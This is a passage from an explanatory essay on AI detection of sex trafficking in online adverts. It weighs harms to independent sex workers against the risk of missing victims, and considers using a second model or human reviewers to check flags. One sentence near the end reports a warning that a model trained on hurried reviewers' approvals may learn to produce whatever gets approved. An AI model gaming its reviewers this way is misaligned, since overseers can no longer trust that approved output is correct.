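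A second reviewer who receives only police and charity records would find no complaint about Ana, no missing-person report and no link to a known trafficker. When the unit then removes the flag from the file, no evidence is left, so under a rule like Detroit's it couldn't seek a warrant. Removing the flag helps Ana most, because it works even if both reviewers think she is a victim.

The unit might still ask a charity to send Ana a message offering support. She can ignore it, as long as the charity doesn't tell the police how she responds. A police visit would be much riskier, because officers could treat the flat she shares with Bea as a brothel.

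Notice of the flag would do little for Ana, because to contest it she would have to tell police that she sells sex, where and with whom. Planted tests and published error rates would help women the software flags later, but deleting her data would help her now. Moyo and colleagues recommend promptly deleting personal data that an agency doesn't need. If the phone number stays in a police database, the next search may flag Bea because of her link to Ana.

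### The argument that caution leaves victims unfound

If a trafficker had been answering the phone for both women, the same steps would have closed the case and left the women with him. In *Backwards Thinking on Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Human Trafficking*, Drake argues that traffickers already count on governments to notice little and act slowly, and are usually right. He thinks the volume of online activity makes manual investigation hopeless. Of about 300 anti-trafficking tools in one database, just over 10% used AI, and by 2024 more than half of those had left the market.

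Drake was the first director of AI at the US Defense Intelligence Agency. He apparently has a tie to Accrete.AI, an AI company, since the editor notes that the article does not necessarily represent the company's views. The editor adds that neither Drake nor the company has a financial interest in the article's publication.

Some people who use the tools support his view. An interviewee told Moyo and colleagues that victims are now in ordinary houses and short-term lets, where police can find them by searching adverts. The researchers also cite an estimate that a tool called Traffic Jam saved over 70,000 hours of investigation in 2020. Such tools are also meant to stop police from planning sting operations on intuition alone. This is a fair point, because intuition produces false positives too, and police don't publish an error rate for it.

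Drake accepts that concerns about bias are valid and that most of these AI tools are unfairly aimed at victims. He would aim the tools at traffickers' money, transport and housing instead. He argues that traffickers often keep their victims offline, so a search for victims' data will find little. His approach would include examining every payment from cryptocurrency wallets linked to trafficking adverts.

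But someone would first have to know which adverts involve trafficking, a problem existing detectors haven't solved. An independent worker who lost her bank account may also pay for adverts with cryptocurrency. Drake also suggests that AI could draft search warrants and charging papers. Faster drafting would not have corrected the application in Robert Dillon's case, where the officer left out the evidence in his favour.

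### The argument against building these detectors

Others object to detection itself. Human Rights Watch criticised the US State Department for encouraging technology companies to use algorithms to find and report signs of trafficking. It pointed to a government campaign that taught hotel staff to look for guests who ask for extra towels or wait at a bar for someone to pick them up. A model trained on such signs would learn a stereotype of sex workers. Better review would not help much if reviewers had learned the same stereotype, and even a correct flag can lead to a rescue the woman doesn't want.

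*Ask before you Build* (Nair, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers, mostly from McGill University and the Mila institute in Montreal, planned to detect trafficking in escort adverts but dropped the detector after talking to organisations led by survivors. They turned instead to a tool that helps survivors keep evidence. An advisory board that includes survivors oversees it. The researchers' framework has developers define the social problem, identify whom a tool would affect, study the context, examine the ethical risks and keep seeking feedback, with the option of stopping at any point.

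Survivors can decide for themselves whether to use such a tool, and a false positive can't send police to a stranger's door. But the tool does little for the women detectors are supposed to find, those who can't contact anybody or don't yet see themselves as victims. Nair and colleagues also admit that their framework gives no clear answers and can be applied just for show if the developers have already decided to build. The paper explains why the project changed but does not measure whether the new tool helps more people than a detector would.

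The two sides partly disagree about what would happen without the software. A detector creates new risks for independent workers if police would otherwise leave them alone, but a carefully limited one might reduce the harm if police would otherwise raid the same flats on a hunch. The case against building a detector is strongest where selling sex is a crime and the police receive the flags. It is weaker for banks, because they must report suspicions of trafficking with or without AI.

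### AI as a second reviewer

Better models could settle the easy flags and leave the doubtful ones to people. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. Reaching 76% reliability required people to review 39.2% of cases for one system and 29.6% for the other.

On the 10,890 flags in the worked example, that difference would be about 1,045 reviews, or 174 hours. How much human work a system can replace therefore depends not only on its accuracy but also on how well it identifies its doubtful answers. If it gives a wrong answer about Ana with high confidence, no person will see her case.

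A second model could instead check every flag from the first. Suppose it also finds 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of innocent adverts. If the two models made unrelated errors, the second would confirm 810 of the 900 correct flags and only about 100 of the 9,990 wrong ones, for a precision of 89%. If the second model repeated 60% of the first one's false positives, 5,994 of them would remain and precision would be 12%. A developer would have to test the second model on the first one's known mistakes, because testing it on ordinary adverts would not reveal the difference.

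Two models are likely to make some of the same mistakes. If both are trained on the same phone-number labels, both will learn to flag massage parlours. Models from different companies may still have learned the same stereotypes from the internet, and both use only the advert as input. The face-matching evidence shows that people and software make different errors, but it does not cover combining two models.

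Training a detector on reviewers' decisions can make its errors more like theirs over time. Moyo and colleagues recommend feeding experts' corrections back into detectors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that tired reviewers approve things too quickly, and that a model trained on these approvals may learn to produce whatever gets approved. A second model trained on reviewers' past decisions would copy their mistakes. Only cases whose outcomes were established by a thorough investigation would be safe to train on.

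Agudo and colleagues propose that a person decide first, AI give a second opinion, and another person or a committee settle any disagreement. Their results show why the last step is necessary. People who had judged correctly often changed their answer after seeing the AI's wrong one. The researchers did not test the full arrangement.

AI could have the more limited job of searching for evidence that a flag is wrong. In Dillon's case, it could have requested the restaurant's app records and pointed out that number-plate cameras had not recorded his vehicles in the county. A detective can check such findings quickly, even if the model that found them is unreliable. The same search would help Ana less, because there may be no record showing that she keeps her earnings and can leave.
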